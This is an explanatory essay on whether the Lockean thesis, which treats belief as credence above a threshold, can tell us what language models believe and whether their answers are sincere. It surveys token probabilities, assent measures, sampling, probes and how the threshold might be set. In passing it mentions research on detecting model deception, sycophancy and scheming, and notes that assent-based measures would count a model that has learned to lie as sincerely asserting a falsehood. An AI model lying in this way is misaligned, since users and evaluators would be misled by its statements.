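# The Lockean thesis for language models: from probability thresholds to belief and assertion

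## What does it mean to read belief off a probability?

The Lockean thesis is a claim in epistemology about how outright belief, which a person either has or lacks, relates to confidence, which comes in degrees. According to the thesis, to believe something is to have confidence in it at or above some threshold. Philosophers developed the idea with humans in mind. It now bears on large language models because these models compute probabilities for the text they produce, and researchers want to know whether that text matches anything the models believe.

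Suppose a user asks a model when a certain bridge opened, and the model answers, "The bridge opened in 1932." The model assigned 1932 a probability of 0.7 and spread the other 0.3 over 1931, 1933 and a few more years. That probability alone doesn't settle whether the model believed its answer or whether the answer was honest. A person who was 70 per cent sure of the date might say "1932, I think". If she left out the "I think", a friend who later learned how unsure she was could fairly complain. But it would be odd to call her a liar, and natural to say she believed the bridge opened in 1932.

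A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Outright belief, also called full belief, is taking the proposition to be true. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, observes that philosophers usually mean outright belief when they discuss norms of belief. He warns that contrasting it with degrees of belief helps only so far, because "degree of belief" is itself ambiguous. Someone who believes neither a proposition nor its negation suspends judgment. To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true. An assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it and a lie if the speaker believes it to be false, though some definitions of lying also require an intent to deceive.

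Calling a model's output an "assertion" may already assume too much. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) instead uses "endorsement" for an output that presents a proposition as true, regardless of any intention or knowledge behind it. It uses "suspension" for an output that explicitly withholds endorsement from both the proposition and its negation, so "I can't be certain, but it opened in 1932" still counts as endorsing 1932. Both terms describe outputs, whereas suspension in philosophy is a state of the believer, so a model can endorse 1932 in its answer while its confidence is only moderate.

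### Where the 0.7 comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein describe the steps in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). The model first converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding, which initially carries information about that token alone. Over many layers, self-attention adds information from earlier tokens to each embedding. In a sentence about a bridge opening, for example, the embedding for "opened" comes to reflect that a bridge opened. The model uses the final embedding to calculate the probabilities for the next token. A program then picks a token, usually one with a fairly high probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

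Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write the probability of each token given all the tokens before it as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of these probabilities. If the model's vocabulary splits 1932 into "193" and "2", and the model assigns 0.8 to "193" and 0.875 to "2" after "193", the probability of the whole date is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7.

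Developers first train such a model to predict the next token across a large body of text, then adjust it with example conversations and rankings of its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the prediction stage directly rewards plausible continuations, not truth. On its face, then, 0.7 is the probability that a certain string comes next, and treating it as confidence about a bridge is a further step. Other numbers could also be treated as the model's confidence, including the one it reports when a user asks how confident it is. For the bridge case, suppose that 0.7 is the model's credence that the bridge opened in 1932.

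### Foley's thesis

Richard Foley named the Lockean thesis in his 1992 paper *The Epistemology of Belief and the Epistemology of Degrees of Belief*. In his version, believing a proposition is rational exactly when one could rationally be confident enough of it for that confidence to count as belief. He named it after remarks in Book IV of John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Locke observes that most of what people think, argue and act upon falls short of certain knowledge, but that some propositions "border so near upon Certainty" that people assent to them as firmly as if they had been demonstrated. He also describes degrees of assent that run from full assurance down to doubt and distrust, and thinks a rational mind matches its assent to the balance of probability.

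Locke hints at the thesis more than he states it. He names no cut-off, and his passages about degrees could be read as a theory of graded assent only. Foley's wording does not fix a number either. Some philosophers hold that the threshold is the same for every proposition, while others let it vary with the subject and the situation.

The name "Lockean thesis" also covers two different claims. Writing t for the threshold:

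- Descriptive version: someone believes p if and only if their credence in p is at least t.
- Normative version: it is rational for someone to believe p if and only if the credence in p that is rational for them is at least t.

Foley's sentence is normative, but he saw that it follows from the descriptive claim. If believing p simply is having a credence of at least t in p, then whenever that credence is rational, so is the belief, because they are the same state. The normative claim does not entail the descriptive one, since one can hold that belief and credence are separate states that ought to correspond but fail to in careless people.

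Sincerity depends on what a speaker actually believes, so judging whether a model was sincere requires the descriptive version. Suppose that t is 0.9 and that the evidence in the model's training text makes it rational to have a credence of 0.97 that the bridge opened in 1932, but the model's actual credence is 0.7. The model does not believe the 1932 date under the descriptive version, even though the normative version implies that it would be rational to. If instead the evidence is thin and supports a credence of only 0.4, but the model's credence is 0.95, its flat answer is sincere but badly founded, and the model is at fault for overconfidence rather than dishonesty.

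Much of the philosophical argument over the Lockean thesis is about what it is rational to believe. An objection of that kind does not by itself refute the descriptive version of the thesis, because a model could form its beliefs by threshold and be irrational in doing so.

Foley was writing about people, so applying his thesis to the bridge case is an extrapolation. If t is above 0.5 and the model's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, the model believes p when its credence in p is at least t, believes the negation of p when that credence is at most 1 − t, and suspends judgment in between. With t at 0.6, the model's credence of 0.7 is high enough for it to believe that the bridge opened in 1932, so its answer is sincere. With t at 0.9, the model suspends judgment, because 0.7 lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Its answer is then not sincere, because it states something the model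 does not believe, but it is not a lie either, because the model does not believe that the date is wrong. At that threshold, the answer would be a lie only if the model's credence in 1932 were 0.1 or lower.

The two verdicts differ only because t changed, not because the model did. Anyone who wants to use the thesis to judge a model's honesty therefore needs to justify their choice of threshold.

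### Why not stop at the number?

For some purposes, a probability such as 0.7 tells us all we need to know, and describing it as a "belief" only loses detail. For example, we can check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy using only its probabilities and the correct answers.

Other practices do not come in degrees. Speakers can hedge by asserting something weaker ("it was probably 1932"), but they still either assert it or don't. Reasoning mostly works the same way. A historian who believes that the bridge opened in 1932 will conclude that a photograph of ordinary traffic on it cannot date from 1930, and will use that conclusion to date the cars. She does not track a small chance of error through every later step, because that would be impractical. It would also be strange to accuse somebody of having lied to degree 0.3, since an accusation of lying is all-or-nothing.

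Research on language models has inherited this vocabulary. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and scheming are all defined in terms of a model's beliefs and intentions. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), whether behaviour is strategic deception or a mere reflex depends on what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, compares their statements with beliefs that the testers elicit separately. All of this work needs facts about what a model believes, and a probability alone doesn't settle that. The simplest way to settle it would be to count the model as believing a claim when its probability for that claim reaches a threshold.

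### Whether models believe anything

Whether models have beliefs at all is in dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein consider internal representations and dispositions to act separately, and they think the case for representations is strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited those activations, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein stop short of attributing beliefs, however, because nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and a slight rewording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. They call this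 instability potentially the most serious threat to their subject. In response, they suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the beliefs may hold steady while only the outputs vary. Millière and Buckner describe a more sweeping sceptic, who holds that ascribing beliefs to a word-predictor is a category error that comes from anthropomorphism. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that arguments for scepticism tend to beg the question, and that belief, unlike conscious experience, may be metaphysically undemanding. Even so, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* concedes, a sceptic could accept every finding that belief-talk predicts what models do and still deny that they believe anything. The disagreement then seems to be about the word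 "belief". The instability objection is better because evidence can bear on it.

We can test the Lockean thesis without first settling whether language models have beliefs. The question is whether, if a model has graded confidence in propositions, confidence above some threshold amounts to belief. A sceptic about machine belief can consider this without conceding that models have beliefs. Someone who is sure that they do still has to answer it, because models could have beliefs that no threshold captures.

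There is some support for the "if". Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network that underlies current language models, on sequences generated by processes whose states were hidden from the network. The network's internal activations came to encode information about those states, in a geometric arrangement that matched how an ideal observer would, in theory, update its beliefs about them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this information as, in effect, the network's credences. But these processes were small and artificial, very different from facts about dates and bridges. Millière and Buckner also report that Keeling and Street (2025) doubt that any current method reliably measures a language model's credences.

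Goldstein and Levinstein mention that belief might also require a model to tag sentences internally as true or false and use the tags in determining what text to output. They leave open whether models do this. A threshold on credence is one way such a tag could work, but an analyst can draw a line at 0.9 across any set of probabilities, including a weather forecaster's. If nothing in a model's processing or behaviour depends on whether its credence in a sentence is above 0.9, then saying that it believes the sentence means only that its credence is high.

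## Which of a model's probabilities would count?

The bridge example treated the model's probability of 0.7 for the string "1932" as its credence that the bridge opened in 1932. But many strings can express one proposition, so a model may divide its probability among them. If it gave 0.5 to "1932" and 0.2 to "March", which it would almost always follow with "1932", the figure for "1932" would drop to 0.5 even though the total probability of that year would be about the same. The figure also depends on the preceding words. A model may give "1932" a different probability after "The bridge opened in" than after "The opening of the bridge was in", even though the completed sentences would mean the same thing.

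Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024, revised November 2025) add in *Are Language Models Rational?* that the higher a credence is, the harder it should be for new evidence to dislodge the belief. A next-word probability need not indicate how hard a belief is to dislodge.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that researchers who attribute credences to models are speaking literally. These researchers mean a state inside the model that helps to explain what it does, as a person's confidence helps to explain what she does. Keeling and Street argue that researchers can't just mean the probability that one token follows others, because they attribute credences about many things besides text. Nor do researchers just mean a number that is useful because it is calibrated, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the claims a model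 rates at 80 per cent are true. A model could achieve that by imitating a well-calibrated person, and researchers who want honest models want to know the model's own confidence. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have such states, but they think the evidence is inconclusive and doubt that current methods would detect them.

### The probability of the sentence

The most direct way to get a probability for a whole claim is to write it as a sentence and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The result shrinks as the sentence gets longer. Keeling and Street calculate that fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014, which is below any threshold worth considering. Adding "as it happens" to a sentence would also lower the model's supposed credence without changing the claim.

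Taking the fiftieth root corrects for length and gives back 0.8. But 0.8 is the average predictability of the words, which can be high for reasons unrelated to truth. A popular misconception may be easier to predict than a true sentence about an obscure bridge, because many people have written the misconception down. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against basing a probabilistic model of the world on token probabilities. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports that they are unreliable even for a question about language itself.

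### The probability of assent

A yes-or-no question turns a proposition into something that a model can answer in one token. Hofweber and colleagues build on this in what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model and look at how probable a "yes" is. Writing cr(p) for the model's credence in p, their first attempt at a definition is:

cr(p) = P(Yes | Is it the case that p?)

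They reject this as too low, because a model can also assent with "yeah" or "indeed". An experimenter could instruct the model to answer only "yes" or "no", or block every other output. But that changes the prompt or the model, and they want a definition that applies to any model as it stands. So they collect all the ways of assenting, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", into a set AS, and add up their probabilities:

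as(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), summing over every s in AS

This is still too low. Some of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question, for example by stating that an AI model cannot address such issues, and these replies count neither for nor against p. Hofweber and colleagues therefore define ds(p) in the same way for all the ways of dissenting, such as "no" and "never". The definition they adopt compares assent with assent and dissent together:

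cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

For practical purposes, they offer a "Yes-No approximation", which counts only the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". How closely it matches the full definition has to be tested for each model.

In an invented example, a model is asked whether a claim is true and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.62, "yes" 0.15, "Correct" 0.08 and "No" 0.05. The remaining 0.10 goes to tokens that mean neither yes nor no.

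| Definition of credence | Calculation | Result | Belief at a threshold of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" alone | 0.62 | 0.62 | No |
| All assents | 0.62 + 0.15 + 0.08 | 0.85 | No |
| Assents as a share of assents and dissents | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.94 | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.9, the model believes the claim under only one of the three definitions. The Yes-No approximation, which counts only the capitalised tokens, gives 0.62 / 0.67, or about 0.925. It agrees with the adopted definition about whether the model believes the claim at a threshold of 0.9, but not at 0.93.

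Keeling and Street consider the same three definitions and also reject the last one, because a model can answer "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" or "unsure" as well as "yes" or "no". All of these words express attitudes to the claim, so it seems arbitrary to count only some of them. But if they all count, a model that gives 0.70 to "Yes" and 0.12 to "probably" has two scales of confidence, one in the probabilities and one in the meanings of the words. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine them.

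Hofweber and colleagues exclude such expressions deliberately. On their account, "I am quite sure that p" amounts to "p, and I am quite sure of it", and only the first half is assent. They want to be able to check whether a model's hedges match its credence, which would be difficult if the hedges had been used to calculate the credence. That is a good reason to exclude hedges, but it means that models that answer very differently can have the same credence. Suppose that a model gives 0.90 to "Probably", 0.09 to "Yes" and 0.01 to "No". Counting only "Yes" and "No", its credence is 0.9, the same as for a model that gives 0.90 to "Yes" and 0.10 to "No". At a threshold of 0.9, both models believe the claim outright, although the first would hedge nine times out of ten.

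The definition also allows a model's credences in a proposition and its negation to add up to more or less than 1. Hofweber and colleagues hold that rationality requires them to add up to 1, but a model can violate this requirement. A model biased towards answering "yes" might have a credence of 0.94 that the bridge opened in 1932 and 0.91 that it did not. At a threshold of 0.9, the Lockean thesis would then imply that the model believes both. The division into belief, suspension and disbelief only works for a model whose answers to such pairs of questions are consistent.

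There is a worse problem for judging honesty. Hofweber and colleagues say that their method measures "revealed belief", the belief shown in a model's answers to questions, and that it fails for models that have learned to lie. If a model were disposed to answer "Yes" to something it took to be false, the formula would assign it a high credence in that falsehood, and its lie would be counted as a sincere assertion.

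A high score also does not establish that the model has a belief to measure. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the standard of correctness for belief is truth, and that a model trained only to predict text has no internal states with that standard. Further training that rewards truthfulness may produce such states, but their formula gives a number with or without that training.

### Repeated answers and reported confidence

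Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. Keeling and Street explain that if a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer that it is about 95 per cent confident in that answer. If it names him in only 40 trials and other directors in the rest, they infer about 40 per cent. This approach suits open questions because researchers can group answers that mean the same thing.

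The count depends on settings that the user chooses, however. One is the temperature, T. Before a model produces probabilities, it calculates a score for each token, called a logit. It then converts the logit xₖ of token k into a probability:

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σ e^(xᵢ/T)

Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. In a simplified bridge case, suppose that 1932 has a probability of 0.7 at a temperature of 1 and that 1931 has the other 0.3. The probability of 1932 rises to 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.97 at 0.25, and it falls to 0.60 at a temperature of 2. So a user could raise the probability of 1932 above a threshold of 0.9 just by lowering the temperature.

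Another setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. If p is 0.6, only 1932 remains, and the model gives the same answer in all 100 trials.

Keeling and Street suggest avoiding this problem by using a temperature of 1, typically the value in training, and setting p to 1 so that no tokens are excluded. But the frequencies of one-token answers then converge on the token probabilities. Counting "Yes" answers becomes a slow way of estimating the probability of "Yes", and all the difficulties about assent apply again. Keeling and Street also find no mechanism to guarantee that the distribution of a model's answers reflects its credences, if it has any.

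Asking the same question repeatedly can also miss how fragile an answer is. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose checking instead whether a model's responses are coherent across related concepts. Items that did well on this check held up relatively better when they added interfering material to the context.

It would be simpler to ask the model how confident it is. The number it gives is at least about the proposition, and nobody has to sort its words into assent and dissent. Keeling and Street object that the model generates this number by the same random draw as the rest of its text, so a single report can't directly reveal a credence. This objection isn't very damaging by itself, because people's reports of their confidence vary too, and Keeling and Street allow that a cluster of reports around 95 per cent might be evidence of a credence near 0.95. Their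 other objection, which is harder to answer, is that models learn to mimic how people talk, including how they express confidence, so a model could produce a plausible figure without having any credence in the proposition.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that models' stated confidence is largely detached from their accuracy. That alone is little evidence that the statements are insincere, because an overconfident person can sincerely report confidence that doesn't match their accuracy. But they also found, across three open-weight models and four datasets, that the models encode stated confidence and calibration along directions at right angles to each other. This suggests that a model may have information about the reliability of its answer that it doesn't use when stating its confidence. Reported probabilities can still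 predict some of a model's choices, which is a reason not to discard them.

### Looking inside the model

An experimenter can measure a person's credences by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that neither method works on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter any number inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a representation of truth. This could be a true-or-false tag of the kind Goldstein and Levinstein describe, or a level of confidence.

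The usual tool is a probe trained to tell true sentences from false ones. Many probes produce a number between 0 and 1, though some, such as those in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), sort statements into true, false and neither. Strictly, the number is the probe's estimate that a sentence belongs with those researchers labelled true, not the model's credence. Keeling and Street add that activations could predict truth without being beliefs. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, a probe could pick those up instead.

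Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for deciding whether a probe has found something belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to different degrees.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about matters where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help to explain why models perform so well. If the model has credences, they should score well under a rule that rewards honest and accurate forecasts. But accuracy alone is a weak test, because on any usable set of sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy and got impressive results on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann tested those probes on negated sentences in *Still no lie detector for language models*. On one set of common facts,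 accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and likewise warns that probes probably capture a mixture of objective truth and widely accepted human belief.

Coherence requires the attitudes that a probe extracts to be logically consistent or, if they are credences, to obey the laws of probability. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the result unchanged, and a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. Coherence is not enough by itself either,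 because what most Westerners believe might also be roughly coherent, and a probe could detect that instead of what the model believes.

Uniformity requires a single way of decoding the representation to work across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein want this mainly for practical reasons, since a probe that works only where the answers are already known isn't much use. They cite some weak evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true statements from false ones could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

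To meet the use requirement, a model must rely on the representation when it produces its output. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by changing the activations that seemed to encode truth and checking how the probabilities of "True" and "False" shifted. Even a successful intervention needs interpreting, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both use their actual beliefs, but in very different ways.

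In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that held across domains. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have belief-like attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do.

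This partly answers Keeling and Street's doubt about whether there is anything in a model to measure. It supports the Lockean thesis less, because the thesis depends on coherence more than on the other three. If a probe gives 0.92 to a sentence and 0.87 to a paraphrase, the difference hardly affects the probe's accuracy. But with a threshold of 0.9, the model would believe the claim in one wording and suspend judgment in the other.

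### What a threshold claim has to specify

Suppose someone says a model believes the bridge opened in 1932 because its credence is above 0.9. We need to know how they measured the credence, including which words they counted as assent and which temperature they used, because each of these choices can move the result across the threshold.

The probability also depends on how the prompt is worded. Keeling and Street note that models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the two questions mean the same thing. Averaging over many wordings would reduce the effect of any one wording, but someone would still have to choose the wordings and justify treating the average as the credence.

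A model's probabilities also depend on context, which is the rest of its input, such as earlier conversation or an attached document. Some of this influence is legitimate, since a document that gives the date of the bridge should change the model's confidence. But *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models respond with low confidence when given irrelevant evidence, which should not affect their confidence.

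A complete claim would therefore be something like this: when the model is asked "Is it the case that the bridge opened in 1932?" at the start of a new conversation, at a temperature of 1, 94 per cent of the probability it assigns to assent and dissent goes to assent, so at a threshold of 0.9 it believes that the bridge opened in 1932. A report that the same model suspends judgment, based on a probe or made after a different conversation, need not contradict this. A value of 0.9 on a probe may correspond to a quite different state of the model from 0.9 on the assent measure, so a threshold that suits one may be wrong for the other.

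## How high should the threshold be?

Foley gave limits for the threshold but no figure. It has to be above one half, because it would be strange to believe that the bridge opened in 1932 while thinking it at least as likely that it didn't. It has to be below 1, because people believe many things without being certain of them. Foley saw that no number between these limits is an obvious choice, but he replied that this is no objection to the thesis, because belief is itself vague. Baldness is vague in the same way, since some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest.

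Rosanna Keefe argues in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* that talk of belief is vague and that some states are borderline cases of belief, which she calls vague beliefs. She notes that someone who appeals to a vague threshold doesn't have to explain why it is at 0.75 instead of 0.749.

Vagueness is less helpful for testing a model's honesty. If the vague region runs from 0.6 to 0.9, a model with a credence of 0.7 in the answer 1932 is a borderline believer, and there may be no fact about whether its unhedged answer was sincere. A tester could accept this, since people have borderline beliefs too, and set such cases aside. But the tester would also have to justify where the region begins and ends, and philosophers disagree about that by far more than 0.001.

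### From barely likely to certain

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is Weak*, argue that believing a proposition only requires thinking it likely. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, illustrate this with Liam, whose friend John is bringing takeaway to dinner. Liam thinks it 55 per cent likely that John will bring Indian food, 25 per cent Chinese, 15 per cent Thai and 5 per cent Italian. If someone asks Liam what he thinks John will bring, "I think he'll bring Indian" seems a perfectly good reply. It also sounds incoherent to say "It will probably happen, but I don't think it will", though there is nothing wrong with saying "It will probably happen, but I don't know that it will".

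Some of the evidence comes from negation. "I don't think it will rain" usually means "I think it won't rain", but "I don't know that it will rain" doesn't mean "I know it won't". Hawthorne and colleagues take this as a sign that "think" and "believe" stand for a weak attitude. Roger Clarke, in *Strong Belief Is Ordinary*, replies that several other English expressions for attributing belief fail both this test and another that Hawthorne and colleagues use. For instance, somebody who isn't convinced that it will rain need not be convinced that it won't. So the verb "believe" might stand for something weak while the ordinary concept of belief is stronger.

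If sincerity requires only the weak attitude, a credence of 0.7 is more than enough, and the model that answered "1932" was sincere. But a model that answered with a credence of 0.55 would also count as sincere, even though it gave its answer a 45% chance of being wrong.

Mandelkern and Dorst allow belief at even lower probabilities. Suppose that Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and that 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. If asked who will win, you could naturally say "I think Claire will win", although you give her only a 25 per cent chance. Any fixed threshold low enough to count this as belief would also have you believe that Claire will lose, which has a probability of 75 per cent. As van Eijck and Renne (2014) note in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, any threshold below one half allows someone to believe a proposition and its negation at the same time.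 Anyone who accepts the Claire case therefore needs a standard that treats "Claire will win" and "Claire will lose" differently.

At the other extreme, some philosophers hold that belief requires a credence of 1. Keefe says a central motivation for this view is that 1 is the only high credence that doesn't look arbitrary. The usual objection is that someone certain the bridge opened in 1932 should bet her house on it to win a penny, and hardly anyone who believes such a thing would take that bet.

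These philosophers were discussing people, and their view fits language models awkwardly. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so, rounding aside, no token gets exactly 1. The measure that compares assent with dissent therefore always leaves some probability for "no". If belief required certainty on that measure, a model would believe nothing, not even that Paris is in France.

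Other philosophers let the threshold vary with the stakes. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that the bridge dates from 1932, and two users ask for the date. One is writing a pub quiz, and the other is an engineer who needs the date to decide which type of steel the builders used. On this view, the model could believe the date in the quiz-writer's conversation and suspend judgment in the engineer's. This fits the way people check more carefully when more depends on the answer. But people also check things they believe. A traveller who believes her passport is in her bag may look again before leaving for the airport, and her small remaining doubt and the consequences of missing her flight are enough to explain why.

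The view has odd consequences for models in particular. A user could remove a model's belief by mentioning that a lot depends on the date, without providing any evidence about the bridge. And because a model holds many conversations at once, it could believe the date in one and suspend judgment in another, with the same credence in both. Someone who thinks that each conversation produces a separate agent may not mind this, but everyone else has a reason to keep the stakes out of belief and consider them when the model decides what to do.

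Sarah Moss (2019), in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, offers a way to combine certainty with flexibility. People can say, loosely but acceptably, that a train left at three o'clock when it left at 3.02, if the two minutes don't matter for their purposes. Similarly, on Moss's account, we can describe someone as believing a proposition when she is close enough to certain of it for the purposes at hand, and we may withdraw the description when a small doubt becomes important.

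If this is right, the threshold has no fixed value, just as there is no fixed number of minutes past three that still counts as three o'clock. The model is then in the same state in its conversations with both users, and only the acceptable description of that state changes. This is easier to accept than the idea that the model loses its belief when an engineer joins the conversation. But it also means that "the model believes the bridge opened in 1932" is partly a statement about how much precision the person describing the model needs.

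### What an error costs

Another approach is to calculate the threshold from what belief is supposed to achieve. A believer wants to believe truths and avoid believing falsehoods. Suppose that a true belief earns R points, a false belief costs W points and suspending judgment scores 0. If c is the believer's credence in p, the expected score for believing p is

cR − (1 − c)W

This is greater than 0 when c(R + W) is greater than W, so believing p pays if and only if

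c > W / (R + W)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the penalty for a false belief equals the reward for a true one, the threshold is 0.5. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the date is 1932, and a true belief scores 1. Its expected score for believing the date is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 with the equal penalty and 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 with the larger one. When the credence is exactly at the threshold, believing and suspending judgment have the same expected score, so the calculation is consistent with requiring either "at least t" or "more than t" for belief.

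Foley's limits follow from two assumptions about the scores. The threshold is above one half whenever the penalty for a false belief, W, is larger than the reward for a true one, R. It is below 1 as long as R is more than zero and W is finite.

The same calculation applies to a bet. Someone who buys a ticket that costs t and pays 1 if p is true gains 1 − t when p is true and loses t when it is false. With R = 1 − t and W = t, the threshold is exactly t. Van Eijck and Renne accordingly call their threshold a betting threshold and summarize their account of belief as "willingness to bet".

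Kenny Easwaran in 2016 and Kevin Dorst in 2019 defended the Lockean thesis with arguments of this kind, with points for accuracy in place of money. Someone who wants her beliefs to be as accurate as possible, judged by her own credences, will believe the propositions above the threshold and no others. This improves on stipulating a cut-off because it explains why a rational believer would have one. But it supports only the normative version of the thesis, and leaves open whether an actual person or model forms beliefs this way. The scoring also treats each belief separately, with no bonus for a consistent set.

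It also doesn't explain the values of R and W. A threshold of 0.9 amounts to the claim that a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, and someone who doubts the threshold has no obvious reason to accept that ratio. We could base the values on the practical consequences of being right or wrong, but then the threshold again changes with the stakes, and we are back to the problem of the two users.

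The values could instead come from Mandelkern and Dorst's account, which holds that belief and assertion both trade accuracy against informativity, so a specific claim can be worth believing on weak evidence. Some invented scores show how this applies to the Claire case. Suppose every error loses 1 point. "Claire will win" fully answers the question of who will win, so it gains 4 points if true. "Claire will lose" leaves 1,500 possible winners, so it gains only 0.2. The expected score for believing that she will win is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = +0.25, and for believing that she will lose it is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.1. On these scores, it is better to believe that she will win, even though she will probably lose. The thresholds, where the expected score is zero, are 0.2 for believing that she will win and about 0.83 for believing that she will lose.

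This shows how a low credence could be enough for belief without allowing contradictions. But we would also need a value for every claim and every question, and a defender could choose those values to get whatever verdict seemed natural. A tester couldn't apply it to a model without first deciding how much an exact date is worth compared with "some time in the 1930s".

### From believing to saying

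Sincere speakers assert only what they believe, so it would be convenient if one threshold served for both belief and assertion. Whether one threshold is enough depends on what proper assertion requires.

On one view, a speaker needs only to believe a claim to assert it properly. Combined with the Lockean thesis, this view gives belief and assertion the same credence threshold. A certainty norm sets the threshold for assertion at 1, so the two thresholds coincide only if belief also requires certainty.

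A knowledge norm, which Williamson defends, doesn't set a credence threshold for assertion. Suppose that one model has a credence of 0.97 that a bridge opened in 1932, another has the same credence that a different bridge opened in 1951, and only the first date is right. The second model breaks the norm if it asserts its date, because nobody can know a falsehood. A developer could still train a model to answer only when its credence is high, in the hope that most of its answers will be knowledge, but that threshold would be a practical guide to following the norm, not the norm itself.

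Hawthorne and colleagues hold that thinking something likely is enough for believing it but not for asserting it, which requires something closer to complete confidence. Part of their case is that "I think John will bring Indian, but I'm not completely confident that he will" sounds fine, whereas "John will bring Indian, but I'm not completely confident that he will" sounds wrong. If they are right, the assertion threshold is well above the belief threshold. A model with a credence of 0.7 that the date is 1932 might then believe the date and state it sincerely, yet overclaim by stating it without qualification.

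Mandelkern and Dorst reply that assertion is as weak as belief. When Mark asks what John will bring for dinner, Liam can answer "He'll bring Indian" with a credence of 0.55. Asked who will win the office lottery, Jill can answer "It'll be Claire". People also answer "What do you think will happen in the race?" with "Joe will win", leaving out "I think". That would be strange if assertion required much better evidence than belief.

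Mandelkern and Dorst's most extreme case is set on a game show. The host asks when the Seven Years' War began, and the contestant says she knows only that it was in the 1700s. The host tells her to guess, and she says, "The war started in 1760." Everybody in the studio knows that she doesn't know, but Mandelkern and Dorst think her statement is perfectly proper, so assertion can't require knowledge even in a weak sense.

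Mandelkern and Dorst don't mind if others say these speakers are guessing or predicting rather than asserting. But they want a way to tell assertions from guesses without assuming that assertions have stricter standards, and they know of none. They also point out that even a guess or prediction sounds wrong if the speaker adds "but I don't know that", the same oddity that made strong norms for assertion look plausible. Since nobody expects a guesser to know, a requirement of knowledge can't explain in general why such sentences sound wrong.

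Another objection is that hearers can always challenge a weak assertion. If Lucy tells a colleague with one lottery ticket, "You won't win," the colleague can reply, "You don't know that!" But hearers can challenge strong assertions in the same way. Someone who says her car is parked around the block can't rule out that a thief has taken it, but most people would still let her make the assertion.

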